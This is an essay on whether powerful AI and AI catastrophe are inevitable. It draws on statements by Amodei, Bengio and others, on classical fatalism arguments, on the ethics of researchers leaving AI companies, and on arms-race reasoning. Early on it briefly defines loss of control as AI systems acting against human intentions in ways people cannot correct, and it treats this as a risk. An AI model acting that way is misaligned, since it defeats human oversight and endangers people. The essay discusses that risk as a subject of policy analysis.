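# Are powerful AI and AI catastrophe inevitable? Evidence and fatalism in the debate over AI risk

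## What is said to be inevitable, and in what sense

Several companies are trying to build AI that matches or exceeds the best human experts at most intellectual work. Writers call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), transformative AI, superintelligence or powerful AI. Many of its leading proponents treat its arrival as inevitable, as the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch observed in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). Some people who fear the technology also describe the disaster they expect from it as inevitable. Critics of both camps answer that nothing about the future of AI is fixed, and that talk of inevitability hides decisions particular people are making. The debate conflates two questions, whether anyone will build powerful AI and whether catastrophe will follow if they do.

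In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called the progress of AI's underlying technology "inexorable" and added: "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he called it "fundamentally untenable" to think that anyone could stop AI or even slow it down much. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to speed up the automation of work, argued in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) that companies will inevitably create AI agents that replace human workers entirely, and that bans and other barriers "only delay the inevitable."

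These people agree less than their shared vocabulary suggests. Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, think that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it decides. In April 2025, Amodei thought that the order in which people build things was among the main things they could still change, along with the applications they choose and the details of release. But he sees less room for delay than the Mechanize founders do. They concede that societies can delay a technology but deny that they can forgo it, while he rules out any substantial slowing in his January essay.

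That January passage sounds more resigned out of context. Earlier in the essay, Amodei denies that AI misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend, is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles." He thinks humanity's odds are good if people act decisively. In the paragraph after he rules out a stop, he describes "a slight moderation" that he considers realistic, in which democracies deny chips and chip-making equipment to autocracies, gain a lead of a few years, and use some of that lead to build more carefully. So he claims that development will continue, but not that it will end badly. By September 2026, he was urging the whole industry to slow down, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026).

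### Six outcomes, one word

People apply the word "inevitable" to at least six outcomes:

- powerful AI at some time
- powerful AI soon
- AI in its present commercial form
- some misuse of AI
- catastrophic misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause mass harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks
- loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people can no longer correct

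Evidence for one of these claims is usually poor evidence for the next, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from people moving from one claim to the next without noticing.

Amodei writes that the creation of powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment humanity invented the transistor, or arguably from the control of fire. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that powerful AI will arrive soon. The transistor dates from 1947 and the control of fire is older than our species, so powerful AI could be inevitable in this sense and arrive in 2027, in 2090 or in the year 3000. This kind of inevitability therefore cannot support his claim, in the same paragraph, that nobody can substantially slow the technology down. Amodei uses different evidence to argue for "soon", chiefly the scaling laws, the finding that AI systems improve predictably as developers add computing power and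 training tasks. He is also more careful there, saying that powerful AI might be one or two years away or considerably further out, and that the continuation of the trend is "not certain."

People also confuse claims about existing AI with claims about future AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, quotes William Dally, a senior vice president of the chipmaker NVIDIA, who told senators that the AI genie was already out of the bottle because developers had published the algorithms widely. This is hard to dispute for existing algorithms, since nobody can take back a published algorithm. According to the study, other industry witnesses presented future developments as unstoppable too. But if a future system needs an enormous data center and a new generation of chips, governments might still be able to limit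 that hardware, even though older algorithms are public.

Even if powerful AI were certain to arrive, that would not determine what kind of AI people get. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) describes the field's dominant vision, large autonomous systems that outperform humans in more and more areas, as one option among several. It favors systems that add to human creativity and cooperation, and points out that this alternative also has a long history. Discover's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, written by a technology ethicist, compares AI with the car, whose dominance over several decades looks inevitable only in hindsight. Barnett and colleagues call the choice between tools and replacements a false one because, they argue, full replacements will be more competitive in the long run. This is an economic argument about which products win, and someone could doubt it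 while accepting everything they say about the history of invention.

Some misuse of AI is close to inevitable because so many people use it. If one user in a hundred thousand attempts something criminal, a product with a hundred million users has a thousand such people. But catastrophic misuse also requires that someone wants mass death, can cause it, and is not stopped in time. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had the motive and a member trained in virology, and it tried to produce anthrax and Ebola, but Amodei notes that as of 1995 it lacked the expertise and resources to succeed. He worries that language models make such attacks easier. He may well be right, but the evidence for that would have to concern how much help the models give and how well the safeguards hold, since the frequency of petty fraud with chatbots tells us little about either.

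Loss of control also depends on how the systems behave and whether people can correct them. Doubt about whether powerful AI will arrive lowers the risk of losing control of it, but certainty that it will arrive does not settle how high that risk is. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an older essay written for a contest on AI forecasts, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe (roughly, one that destroys humanity or its long-term prospects) at about 12 percent, assuming that someone develops AGI by 2070. Half of this comes from loss of control and half from other AI-related catastrophes. The figures are guesses, but a reader who accepted them and became certain that AGI would arrive by 2070 would still put the chance of catastrophe at about 12 percent, which is far from inevitable.

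### How strong is the claim?

Even when people call the same outcome inevitable, they can mean claims of very different strength. They may mean that it is certain, very likely, or likely unless many actors coordinate. They may also mean that no single actor can stop it, or that all actors together could not. These meanings blend easily, as in Amodei's phrase "probably inevitable", which attaches a probability to a word that is supposed to exclude one.

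The last two strengths need the most care. All the boats in a fishery can together save a fish stock by staying in port, but no single boat can. In his newsletter Obsolete, the journalist Garrison Lovely reports that the most common reply to the question of whether anyone should build AGI at all begins with the flat statement that AGI is inevitable. The reply also includes the reasoning of AI researchers that if they do not build it, someone else will. Like the example of the single boat, this reasoning shows at most that one company's abstention would change little, not that AGI is inevitable. Effective accelerationism, a Silicon Valley movement that wants faster technological progress, does make the full claim. Its manifesto derives the inevitability of AGI from the second law of thermodynamics and describes an engine of technology and capital that "cannot be stopped."

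In a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies risks to human survival, said that caution would not be that hard if humanity were a single player. It could develop its power more slowly and invest in its institutions. But humanity is not a single player, and if one country holds off, others may run ahead. Ord concluded that going slow is extremely difficult in practice and advised against spending effort on it. His pessimism is about coordination, and it leaves open that coordinated action would work if people could achieve it.

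In the January passage, Amodei argues in the same steps. If one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. Amodei does not see how anyone could persuade those countries to stop, given the value of the technology and the lack of a meaningful way to enforce a deal. This last step is a prediction that a worldwide coalition will not form. The rest of the argument gives no reason to think that such a coalition, if it did form, would fail to hold the technology back. Anthony Aguirre disputes this step in his essay *Keep the Future Human*. He calls the inevitability of AGI "a choice masquerading as fate" and maintains that hard global limits would need international cooperation, "but less than one might think."

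### Default and best-effort forecasts

Two probabilities help distinguish likelihood from inevitability. The default forecast is the probability of an outcome if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it. The best-effort forecast is the probability of the same outcome, by the same date, if the people able to prevent it make the strongest feasible effort.

An outcome with a 95 percent chance of happening by default and a 60 percent chance with best effort is very likely, and anyone who expects no special effort should plan for it. But it is not inevitable, because effort raises the chance of avoiding it from 5 percent to 40 percent. An outcome with a 97 percent chance by default and a 96 percent chance with best effort can fairly be called inevitable, or nearly so, because effort raises the chance of avoiding it only from 3 percent to 4 percent. The default forecasts differ by only two points,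 so someone who looked at nothing else would think the two cases almost identical.

An inevitability claim therefore needs evidence about the best-effort forecast. Relevant evidence includes what happened when governments tried to restrain comparable technologies, whether rival states could check that each was keeping its promises, and how far a shortage of chips would set developers back. Barnett and colleagues offer evidence of this kind, whether or not it is good evidence, when they cite past bans that failed, and so does Amodei when he points to the missing enforcement mechanism. Rising test scores and spending on data centers are not enough, because they only show what happens when hardly anyone with power is trying to stop the process.

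Ord thinks the risk of existential catastrophe depends on how humanity responds, so his estimates don't describe a fixed fate. He puts the total risk over the next century, from all causes and not only AI, at one in six. That figure already assumes that humanity will notice the danger and respond to it to a considerable degree. Ord thinks the risk would be about twice as high if people carried on as usual, and that they could remove nearly all of it if they responded really well.

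The same pair of numbers helps explain a position that critics often call fatalistic. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, thinks catastrophe is almost certain if development continues, but also that governments can stop development, and it asks them to do so together. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a study of competing narratives about AI, finds a "deterministic and fatalistic logic" in this, while acknowledging that MIRI sees a narrow window for intervention. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely by default but much less likely with the best efforts to prevent it does not consider it inevitable, and has a strong reason to act. Amodei's view in January 2026 was nearly the opposite of MIRI's, since he thought that nobody could stop powerful AI from being built but that disaster was avoidable.

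Both numbers are hard to determine. The newsletter AI Snake Oil argues that the default is harder to define for AI than for climate policy. Climate analysts can separate business as usual from mitigation fairly cleanly, because firms have no reason to care about their emissions without an incentive to cut them. AI companies already try to make their systems controllable and reliable in order to make products that customers will buy. A forecast in which capabilities grow while safety work stands still therefore describes a world that will not occur. The sensible fix is to count ordinary product safety in the default and reserve "special effort" for what goes beyond it, though the line between them will stay blurred.

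The problem with the best-effort forecast is the word "feasible." If it covers anything physically possible, almost no human undertaking is inevitable, since everyone could stop tomorrow. If it covers only what people will in fact choose to do, the best-effort forecast becomes a plain prediction, and every confident prediction becomes a claim of inevitability. The useful meaning is between these two and covers what governments and companies could do if they took the danger seriously but kept their present rivalries and ability to deceive each other. Much of the disagreement between Amodei's essay and Aguirre's is about where in that range a binding international limit falls.

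### Believers, skeptics and determinists

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), by two political scientists at Georgetown University, sorts participants in the debate by how confident they are. It calls people who expect AGI to arrive and transform society "transformationalists," and those who doubt it "skeptics." Strong transformationalists regard the change as inevitable. In 1983, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge published the first statement that a technological singularity (a point of runaway progress beyond human prediction) was bound to come. He said that we could be surer of the event than of the process that would produce it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later based the same conclusion on a law of accelerating returns, under which each technology levels off in an S-shaped curve but the next one climbs more steeply, so that the whole series grows exponentially.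 Weak transformationalists consider the change probable. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, noted that the outcome requires current trends to continue and superintelligence to be technically possible, and held that both are likely but neither is guaranteed.

Skeptics divide along a similar line. Weak skeptics accept long-range forecasting but object to the models. Theodore Modis, a forecaster who spent years arguing with Kurzweil, holds that growth under competition reaches natural limits and levels off. His forecasts have also been wrong. In 2005 he expected internet use to settle at about 72 percent, but in the United States it has since passed 90 percent. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can make meaningful predictions about technology that far ahead, or think that more immediate problems deserve the attention.

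Fisher and Severini place the burden of proof on the transformationalists, who must show that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognizable, that the long-run pattern of history will hold, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. The strong version requires certainty about all three. Someone who gives each condition a 90 percent chance and treats them as independent gets a 73 percent chance that all three hold, which makes the change likely but far from inevitable. But this burden seems too much to ask of the weak version. Amodei's case for powerful AI within a few years rests on about a decade of measurements, and a person can find it persuasive without any opinion on the long run of history. Fisher and Severini also deliberately leave catastrophe out of their classification, which ranks people by their confidence that the change will come and doesn't record whether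 they think anyone could prevent it.

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society adapts to it more than it directs it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a paper on scenarios of AI catastrophe, credits this view with drawing attention to hard physical and technical constraints and helping to map the likely routes of progress. But the view understates how much institutions, interests and organized groups shape a technology as it develops. Determinism can be optimistic or pessimistic. *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* points out that saying social media will connect the world is just as deterministic as saying it will destroy democracy.

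Fatalism is the view that the future will be the same whatever we choose, so trying to change it is pointless. A determinist need not be a fatalist. Barnett and colleagues, for example, believe that physical constraints and economic incentives have already largely fixed the course of civilization, but they also believe that people can hasten or delay what is coming.

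## When a prediction becomes fatalism

The standard argument for fatalism is more than two thousand years old. Cicero, in *de Fato* (*On Fate*, 44 BC), applies it to a sick man. If he is fated to recover, he will recover whether or not he calls a doctor, and if he is fated not to recover, he will not recover whether or not he calls one. One or the other must be his fate, so calling a doctor is useless. Greek philosophers called this the idle argument, because anyone who accepted it would do nothing for the rest of their life.

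Cicero notes that the argument works just as well without fate. It only requires that one of the two statements, "he will recover" or "he will not recover", has always been true. So people can apply the same reasoning to any confident forecast, including one based on scaling laws.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who believed in fate, answered by distinguishing simple facts from compound ones. "Socrates will die on this day" is simple, in his view, because the day stays the same whatever Socrates does. "Laius will father Oedipus" is compound, because Laius cannot have the son without sleeping with his wife. Chrysippus called such facts "confatal", meaning that fate fixes the outcome together with the action that produces it. If the patient is going to recover because a doctor treats him, the treatment is as much a part of his fate as the recovery.

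This reply defeats the general argument, but it leaves open which outcomes are simple and which are compound. Some diseases kill people whatever their doctors do. To call powerful AI inevitable is to claim that it too will arrive whatever people do, and a prediction that it will arrive can be true even if that claim is false.

### The step that fails

In *Bringing About the Past* (1964), the Oxford philosopher Michael Dummett described a version of the argument that he said was very popular in London during the bombing. When the siren sounded, someone would reason that a bomb was either going to kill them or not. If it was, precautions would not work, and if it wasn't, precautions were unnecessary, so there was no point in going to the shelter.

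Some philosophers try to block the fatalist's argument by denying that statements about the future are already true or false. Dummett set this reply aside, because the fatalist can say instead that the statement will become either true or false. Critics of AI inevitability can accept that there is a fact about whether powerful AI will exist in 2040 and still reject fatalism, though they sometimes feel obliged to insist that the future is completely open.

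Dummett also granted what the argument says about people who die. If a bomb kills someone, then any precautions they took did not work. He found the mistake in the part about survivors, which has three steps:

1. You are going to survive the raid.
2. So if you take no precautions, you will survive.
3. So your precautions will not be what saves you.

Whether the second line follows from the first depends on the meaning of "if". Logicians often use a weak "if", which makes a conditional statement true whenever its second half is true, even if the halves are unrelated. In this sense, the second line does follow. But a weak conditional is also true whenever its first half is false. So for a person who does go to the shelter, both "if you take no precautions, you will survive" and "if you take no precautions, you will be killed" are true. Dummett counted precautions as effective if a person who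 takes them survives and a person who does not take them dies. Precautions can be effective in this sense even when the second line is true, so the third line does not follow.

Someone could instead read "if" in a stronger sense, as a claim about what would happen. Then the third line follows from the second, but the second no longer follows from the first. Suppose a woman is in the shelter when a bomb flattens her bedroom. It was already true that she would survive the night, but she would have died if she had stayed in bed. The argument fails on either reading, because the fatalist needs the weak "if" to reach the second line and the strong "if" to reach the third. Dummett preferred to fault the last step, because the strong "if" is notoriously hard to define.

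The AI version of the argument is that someone is going to build powerful AI, so someone will build it even if governments regulate it, so regulation will make no difference. It has the same gap, because the prediction leaves open when the technology is built, how, by whom and how safely. Even if the prediction is true, regulation may be one reason the technology arrives in 2040 and not in 2030, or comes from a developer that has tested it properly. Joe Benton, a researcher who left Anthropic's safety team in late summer 2026, hopes to affect the timing. He writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that even holding AI progress at its present pace, when companies are trying to go much faster, could be a win. Someone could agree with that and still expect powerful AI to arrive eventually.

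*Resisting Deterministic Thinking* also rejects the idea that every future is equally open, because some futures are plainly more likely than others. It recommends thinking about how an intervention changes the odds. Chemotherapy, for example, makes some outcomes more likely and others less likely, by an amount that depends on the cancer and the patient. A doctor who thinks this way can give a bleak prognosis and still start treatment.

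Dummett also distinguished two ways of knowing the future. People can predict an event from causal laws, or they can know what will happen because they intend to make it happen. "I will be in the office tomorrow" usually expresses the second kind of knowledge. An AI company head's announcement that superintelligence is coming is partly a forecast and partly a plan. In *The inevitability fetish*, the political theorist Jodi Dean interprets such claims mostly as plans, paraphrasing them as "we can do this and will do this." A plan may be very good evidence of what a company will do, but it is poor evidence that the company has no alternative, because people can change their plans.

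### Inevitability as an alibi

Chrysippus's reply explains why calling the doctor can still be useful, but if fate fixes the call as well as the recovery, it's not obvious that the patient decides anything. According to Cicero, the philosopher Carneades argued that nothing would be in our power if earlier causes produced everything, but some things are in our power, so fate does not produce everything. Others added that praise and blame would be unjust if fate governed what people want and do.

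Isaiah Berlin revived this concern in *Historical Inevitability*, a lecture published in 1954. He had delivered it under the title "History as an Alibi", according to records at Wolfson College, Oxford. Berlin attacked theories that explain history by vast impersonal forces, such as the rise of a class or the laws of social development. If such forces produce events and no individual could have acted differently, it makes little sense to hold anyone responsible. He argued that people who truly believed in determinism would have to abandon much of the way they think and talk about each other, and that hardly anyone does. He didn't claim to have refuted determinism.

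His original title fits some talk about AI well. An executive who says that nobody can stop the technology can use that claim to excuse each decision to release a new system. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) made a similar complaint in an October open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He recalled that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had just told the UN Security Council that "we have a choice in front of us." Bengio agreed, but wrote that the heads of the big AI companies do not act as if they believe it.

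Determinists reply that explaining an action does not excuse it, and Chrysippus had a version of this reply. Someone who pushes a cylinder starts it moving, but it rolls because of its own shape. Similarly, outside events prompt a person to act, but what they do depends on their character. Gellius, in *Noctes Atticae*, a Roman miscellany of the second century AD, reports that Chrysippus held both that fate is an unalterable chain and that we control our plans and decisions. On this account, competition is the push that explains why an AI company is in a hurry, but people can still blame the company for what it does in its hurry.

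Everyday judgments support the determinist up to a point. A court can explain a fraud by the defendant's debts and still convict. People excuse a driver who has a heart attack at the wheel because no decision by the driver would have made a difference. When AI executives set a release date or the size of a safety team, a different decision would usually have led to a different result, even if they lost money or their jobs. Berlin would object that this isn't enough, since on the determinist's view the executives could not have decided differently either. Philosophers still disagree about this objection. But determinism does little to show that AI in particular is inevitable. If earlier causes fix everything, they fix treaties, strikes and resignations too, and we can't tell from determinism alone whether they lead to a data center or a ban on data centers.

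### If I don't, someone else will

A person can accept full responsibility for their choices and still think those choices change nothing. They might reason that if they refuse to do something, someone else will do it, which is known as the replaceability argument. This argument doesn't depend on a belief in fate, but it does assume that other people are willing to take their place.

In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) treated the argument that someone else would do the work anyway as one of several that play down the importance of a single person's act. He thought most people would hesitate to take it very seriously in practice, but he also found it very hard to rebut, especially for people who judge decisions wholly or mainly by their consequences. If the same weapon is finished on the same day whoever designs it, such a person struggles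 to say what the designer did wrong.

A related argument is that one person's contribution is too small to matter. Glover answers with a case in which a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch. In the first raid, each bandit steals one villager's plate of beans. In the second, each takes a single bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, yet the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concluded that people who jointly cause a harm are each responsible for a share of it, even when no single share is large enough to notice. The course notes for Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) call this the principle of divisibility. The principle is a good answer to a researcher who says that one person among thousands cannot affect the pace of AI, because pace, like hunger,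 comes in degrees.

Some harms occur only once enough people have contributed. Kagan (2011) describes cases in which a large group brings about a bad result although it seems to make no difference what any one member does. One person's action can still have an expected effect, because it might be the one that triggers the result. Suppose a company can absorb four resignations but has to postpone a training run by five weeks after the fifth. A researcher who doesn't know how many colleagues will leave might put the chance that their own resignation is the fifth at one in five. On that estimate, resigning delays the run by an average of one week.

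Replaceability is a different problem, since a substitute may undo whatever the refusal achieved. In an example with invented numbers, a researcher is deciding whether to refuse to work on a more capable model. With her on the team, the project has a 1 percent chance of causing a serious accident. If she refuses, the company loses a week finding someone else, and other people use the week to improve safeguards, which lowers the chance by 0.05 percentage points.

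Suppose her replacement is less careful and adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk. Her refusal then raises the chance of an accident from 1 percent to 1.15 percent. If only consequences count, and there are no others, she should do the work. If her replacement is exactly as careful as she is, her refusal lowers the chance to 0.95 percent. Someone else will still do the job, but later, and that delay does a little good. If she doesn't know which kind of replacement the company will find, refusing lowers the risk on average as long as the chance of a less careful one is below one in four.

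Several things could change the answer. The replacement probably comes from another job, perhaps at another AI company, which then has a vacancy to fill. The researcher will do something else with her time, which may be worth more than the week's delay. But a delay at a careful company could do harm by helping a careless rival catch up. These questions are mostly empirical, and people overlook them when they say "someone else will do it".

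A refusal can also affect what other people do. Glover observed that acts of moral independence help to create a climate in which "social pressures are less". Something like this happened in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of gambling with people's lives. He had spent three years at the two companies researching pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its general abilities. The software engineer Antonin (2026) writes in *Good people refuse to do bad things* that Coxon left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested, and that his announcement drew more than 115 million views. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that important staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning. Benton had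 already left, but writes that Coxon's resignation made him want to explain his own reasons sooner. Anthropic could presumably hire another pretraining researcher, but that would not undo these effects. Few resignations attract this much attention, though, and they will attract less as more people resign.

The argument also becomes awkward when many people use it. Each researcher at an AI company may be replaceable, but only because others are willing to take the job, and some of them are willing because they think they are replaceable too. Glover worried that people could excuse terrible behavior with bad arguments that it makes no difference. Someone who accepts the argument in the cases where it is sound might therefore prefer to keep it quiet, which is a strange thing to want of a moral principle. The risk of bad excuses is also a good reason to be suspicious when the argument recommends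 a well-paid job.

### Leaving or staying

Benton describes safety researchers at AI companies who feel they must either stop and let "less conscientious people take their place" or carry on and risk taking part in enormous harm. Someone who thinks it wrong to help build something so dangerous has a reason to refuse, even if a careless replacement would make the outcome slightly worse.

Bengio appeals to both worries in his letter. He asks employees to consider whether they want to be part of an effort that may be pushing humanity toward disaster, and tells those who truly prioritize safety that it is time to leave the frontier companies, which build the most advanced systems. He admits there are real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks safety work inside the companies does too little to slow a dangerous race, partly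 because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

He also rejects the claims that make staying look necessary, namely that the United States must get ahead of China and that each American company must get ahead of the others because it alone will behave morally. He thinks that neither country, nor any company, is prepared to build such systems safely. This answers the replaceability argument. In the example above, the case for doing the work depended on the difference between a careful researcher and a careless one. If nobody knows how to do the work safely, that difference is small, and the delay matters more.

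People who stay can accept much of Bengio's diagnosis. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and used to manage Benton, responded to Coxon's resignation by putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. While Coxon resigned, Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic after years of studying catastrophic AI risk at the funder Open Philanthropy. He explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that he would help design the character of Claude, the company's AI model. Someone in that job can hope to affect a widely used system directly. And if the cautious employees all left, or a cautious company closed, competitors who do not believe in the danger might welcome the reduced competition for talent.

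The case for staying is stronger for people who work on safety than for people who make models more capable. Coxon worked on capabilities, so his departure would, if anything, slow that work down. Benton worked on safety, and when a safety researcher leaves, the company may release the same model just as soon, with less testing. Bengio's best reply is that safety work also speeds up releases, because a company can sell a reliable model sooner. The most important factual disagreement between him and the people he is addressing is probably over how often that happens. It must vary by project, since research that makes a chatbot more obedient helps sales, while research that reveals a dangerous flaw may delay a release.

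What people do after they leave an AI company also matters. Benton was about to join METR, which independently evaluates the safety of AI systems, because he thinks the public cannot restrain a technology whose most advanced versions it never sees. Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he writes that Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to its work in October 2026. His letter is partly a recruitment notice, since he says that organizations like his lack time and people. That gives him an interest in researchers leaving, but it also strengthens his argument, because a safety researcher who leaves Anthropic for LawZero is still doing safety research.

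Bengio quotes Coxon as saying that colleagues stayed out of "a kind of fatalism". They had accepted that the race was happening, and thought the best they could do was keep their heads down and make their own work as safe as possible. They were fatalistic about the race at most, since someone who believed that nothing matters would not bother with the safety of their own work. Whether they were right to treat the race as fixed depends on evidence about competition and coordination, and feeling resigned is a poor basis for judging that evidence.

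### From "inevitable" to "desirable"

Dean thinks people conflate three claims when they call AI inevitable: that you cannot stop it, that you should not stop it, and that you should build, adopt and extend it as fast as you can. She illustrates the difference with death. Nobody can stop death, but few people conclude that they should not try to postpone it, and only a monster would want to spread it as fast as possible.

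A modest argument leads from the first claim to something like the second. Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, and effort put into a hopeless cause can't go to a better one. If powerful AI is unstoppable, campaigners should perhaps work on making it safer instead of trying to ban it forever. But this argument gives no reason to think stopping it would be bad, or to oppose slowing it down. It also holds only if stopping powerful AI is hopeless even for everyone acting together, not just for one company or country.

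The third claim needs much more support. Hastening makes sense only if effort can change the date of arrival. So a person who urges everyone to go faster can't consistently claim that the timing is inevitable, and has to admit that people might be able to go slower too.

Earlier arrival also has to be better than later arrival. Suppose that a year with powerful AI brings one unit of benefit and that a catastrophe would do a thousand units of harm. Bringing the technology forward by a year gains one unit. If the lost year of preparation would have reduced the chance of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected loss is also one unit, so hastening does more good than harm only if the reduction would have been smaller than that. Someone with a fatal illness that AI might cure could reasonably value the extra year much more. Someone who cares about all future generations would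 count the catastrophe as far worse.

Inevitability affects this calculation only by removing the option of never building powerful AI. If it is certain to come eventually, delay means losing only the benefits of the years in between, and it gives people time to reduce the danger but cannot remove it altogether. Whether to delay then depends on how good the technology is and how useful the extra time would be, and a person can be sure that AI is coming without knowing either.

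Some people reach the third claim by reasoning about competition. They argue that if a reckless developer is going to build powerful AI soon, a responsible one should hurry to build it first. This could be a good argument, but it requires that being first matters, that the developer in a hurry is the safer one, and that its rivals do not speed up in response. Bengio denies the second premise for every company and for both the United States and China. The third premise is doubtful in any close race. If every developer speeds up equally, they finish in the same order but sooner, with less time to prepare.

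## The argument that competition will force powerful AI to be built

Bengio and the people he criticizes agree that AI developers are racing each other. That race is the best reason anyone has given for thinking that somebody will build powerful AI whatever everyone else would prefer. Vernor Vinge put the argument briefly in 1993, ten years after his first prediction of a singularity. Even if every government feared superhuman machines, he wrote, each advance in automation would bring such a competitive advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else got it first. Spelled out, the argument runs:

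1. Powerful AI is physically possible.
2. Whoever has it quickly gains a large advantage over those who don't.
3. Several companies and states are able to build it.
4. None of them can stop the others.
5. So at least one of them will build it.

The argument as it stands doesn't quite support its conclusion. A company or government will pursue an advantage only if it expects the gains to outweigh the losses, so leaders who think a powerful AI would probably turn on them have a reason not to build it. Even if no developer can stop the others by itself, they might be able to stop one another by agreement. Most of the serious disagreement is about these two points.

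### From possible to built

Hardly anyone in this debate thinks that powerful AI is physically impossible. Human brains are physical systems that do intellectual work, and it would be odd if no other arrangement of matter could do it. It is less clear whether people will build everything that physics allows. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the "technological completion conjecture", which holds that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. His reason is that research on a broad front makes neglected routes easier, until even a tiny effort is enough.

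The conjecture does not include a date. Bostrom accepted that funding can make some capabilities arrive sooner, and that people may never use a capability they have. He also wrote that the conjecture could be false because a technology might be too difficult to develop, however long people try, or because people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research continues elsewhere. A lasting worldwide ban on superintelligence would be an example of the second case, so anyone who cites the conjecture to show that such a ban must fail is assuming what they are trying to prove.

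Barnett and colleagues argue that technologies appear soon after their prerequisites do. They infer from NVIDIA's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and point out that GPT-4 followed in 2022. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to their essay, Luke Drago answers that people chose to create the prerequisites. Google published the research behind today's language models when secrecy would have been more profitable, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose donors expected no return. He thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer. Barnett and colleagues could say that someone else would have made similar choices a little later. That may be true, but the delay could have been three years or thirty, and we can't tell which from a single two-year gap between chips and model.

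Competition can also spread a technology without anyone intending that result. Imagine ten states and an invention that raises economic growth from 1 percent a year to 3 percent. Nine adopt it and one refuses on principle. After 35 years, each of the nine has about doubled in size relative to the one that refused. They can now outspend, buy up or conquer it unless it adopts the invention too. Either way, all the remaining states use the invention. This is selection, much as in biology, and it gives technological determinism a mechanism that it often lacks. Every state chooses freely, yet an observer who knew only the growth rates could have predicted the outcome.

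Selection, however, takes time and requires rivals who are dangerous to each other. A state with nuclear weapons or strong allies can remain economically backward for a long while. Selection also explains the spread of existing technologies better than the invention of new ones. Powerful AI doesn't exist yet, so nobody has lost a war or a market for lack of it. The pressure to build it so far comes mainly from what companies and governments expect, and those expectations can be wrong or change within a year. Selection also favors technologies that make their adopters stronger than their neighbors, so it could not favor one that killed everyone, as some fear powerful AI might.

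### How large and how quick an advantage?

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that societies have held back some technologies, so they limit their claim to those that offer "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". They exclude nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job, and human cloning because it would take decades or centuries to bring benefits. They think AI offers such advantages because it can raise productivity almost everywhere. They compare a better vacuum cleaner, which still needs a person in each room, with a thousand robots, which can clean a thousand rooms at once with nobody there. They argue that a country that declined such machines would soon fall far behind.

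Drago complains that this makes the theory unfalsifiable, because its defenders can call a technology decisive if people develop it and not decisive if they don't. But adoption isn't the only evidence of a decisive advantage, because an economist can estimate how much a technology would yield, and how soon, before knowing whether anyone will adopt it. Barnett and colleagues haven't given a threshold for a decisive advantage, however, so readers have to take their word that cloning falls below it and AI above it.

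It is doubtful that powerful AI would give a state a quick advantage. Ding and Dafoe argue in *Engines of power* that theories of military innovation concentrate on narrow inventions such as nuclear weapons and aircraft carriers. General-purpose technologies like the steam engine, electricity and the computer had "broad, delayed" military effects, largely by making the economy more productive. If powerful AI resembles electricity, a state that gets it two years late loses little and can use those two years for testing.

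Powerful AI might not resemble electricity. If AI takes over AI research, a small lead could grow very fast. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) argues that a decisive military advantage would require an extremely rapid leap, because rivals can keep up with a gradual one. The new system would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, because otherwise the loser could still threaten retaliation. The case for racing is therefore strongest in a scenario for which economic history is a poor guide. That doesn't make the scenario unlikely, but the history of steam engines and telephones can't show that it is likely.

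### Many projects, few contenders

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. Several of the people running them dismissed safety concerns. This count makes a worldwide halt look hopeless, but it includes programs that are far from being able to build powerful AI. Katzke and Futerman expect that only well-resourced states that control AI companies, data centers and chip factories could build the first superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) goes further and models the race as a contest between two states, because computing infrastructure and talent are so concentrated.

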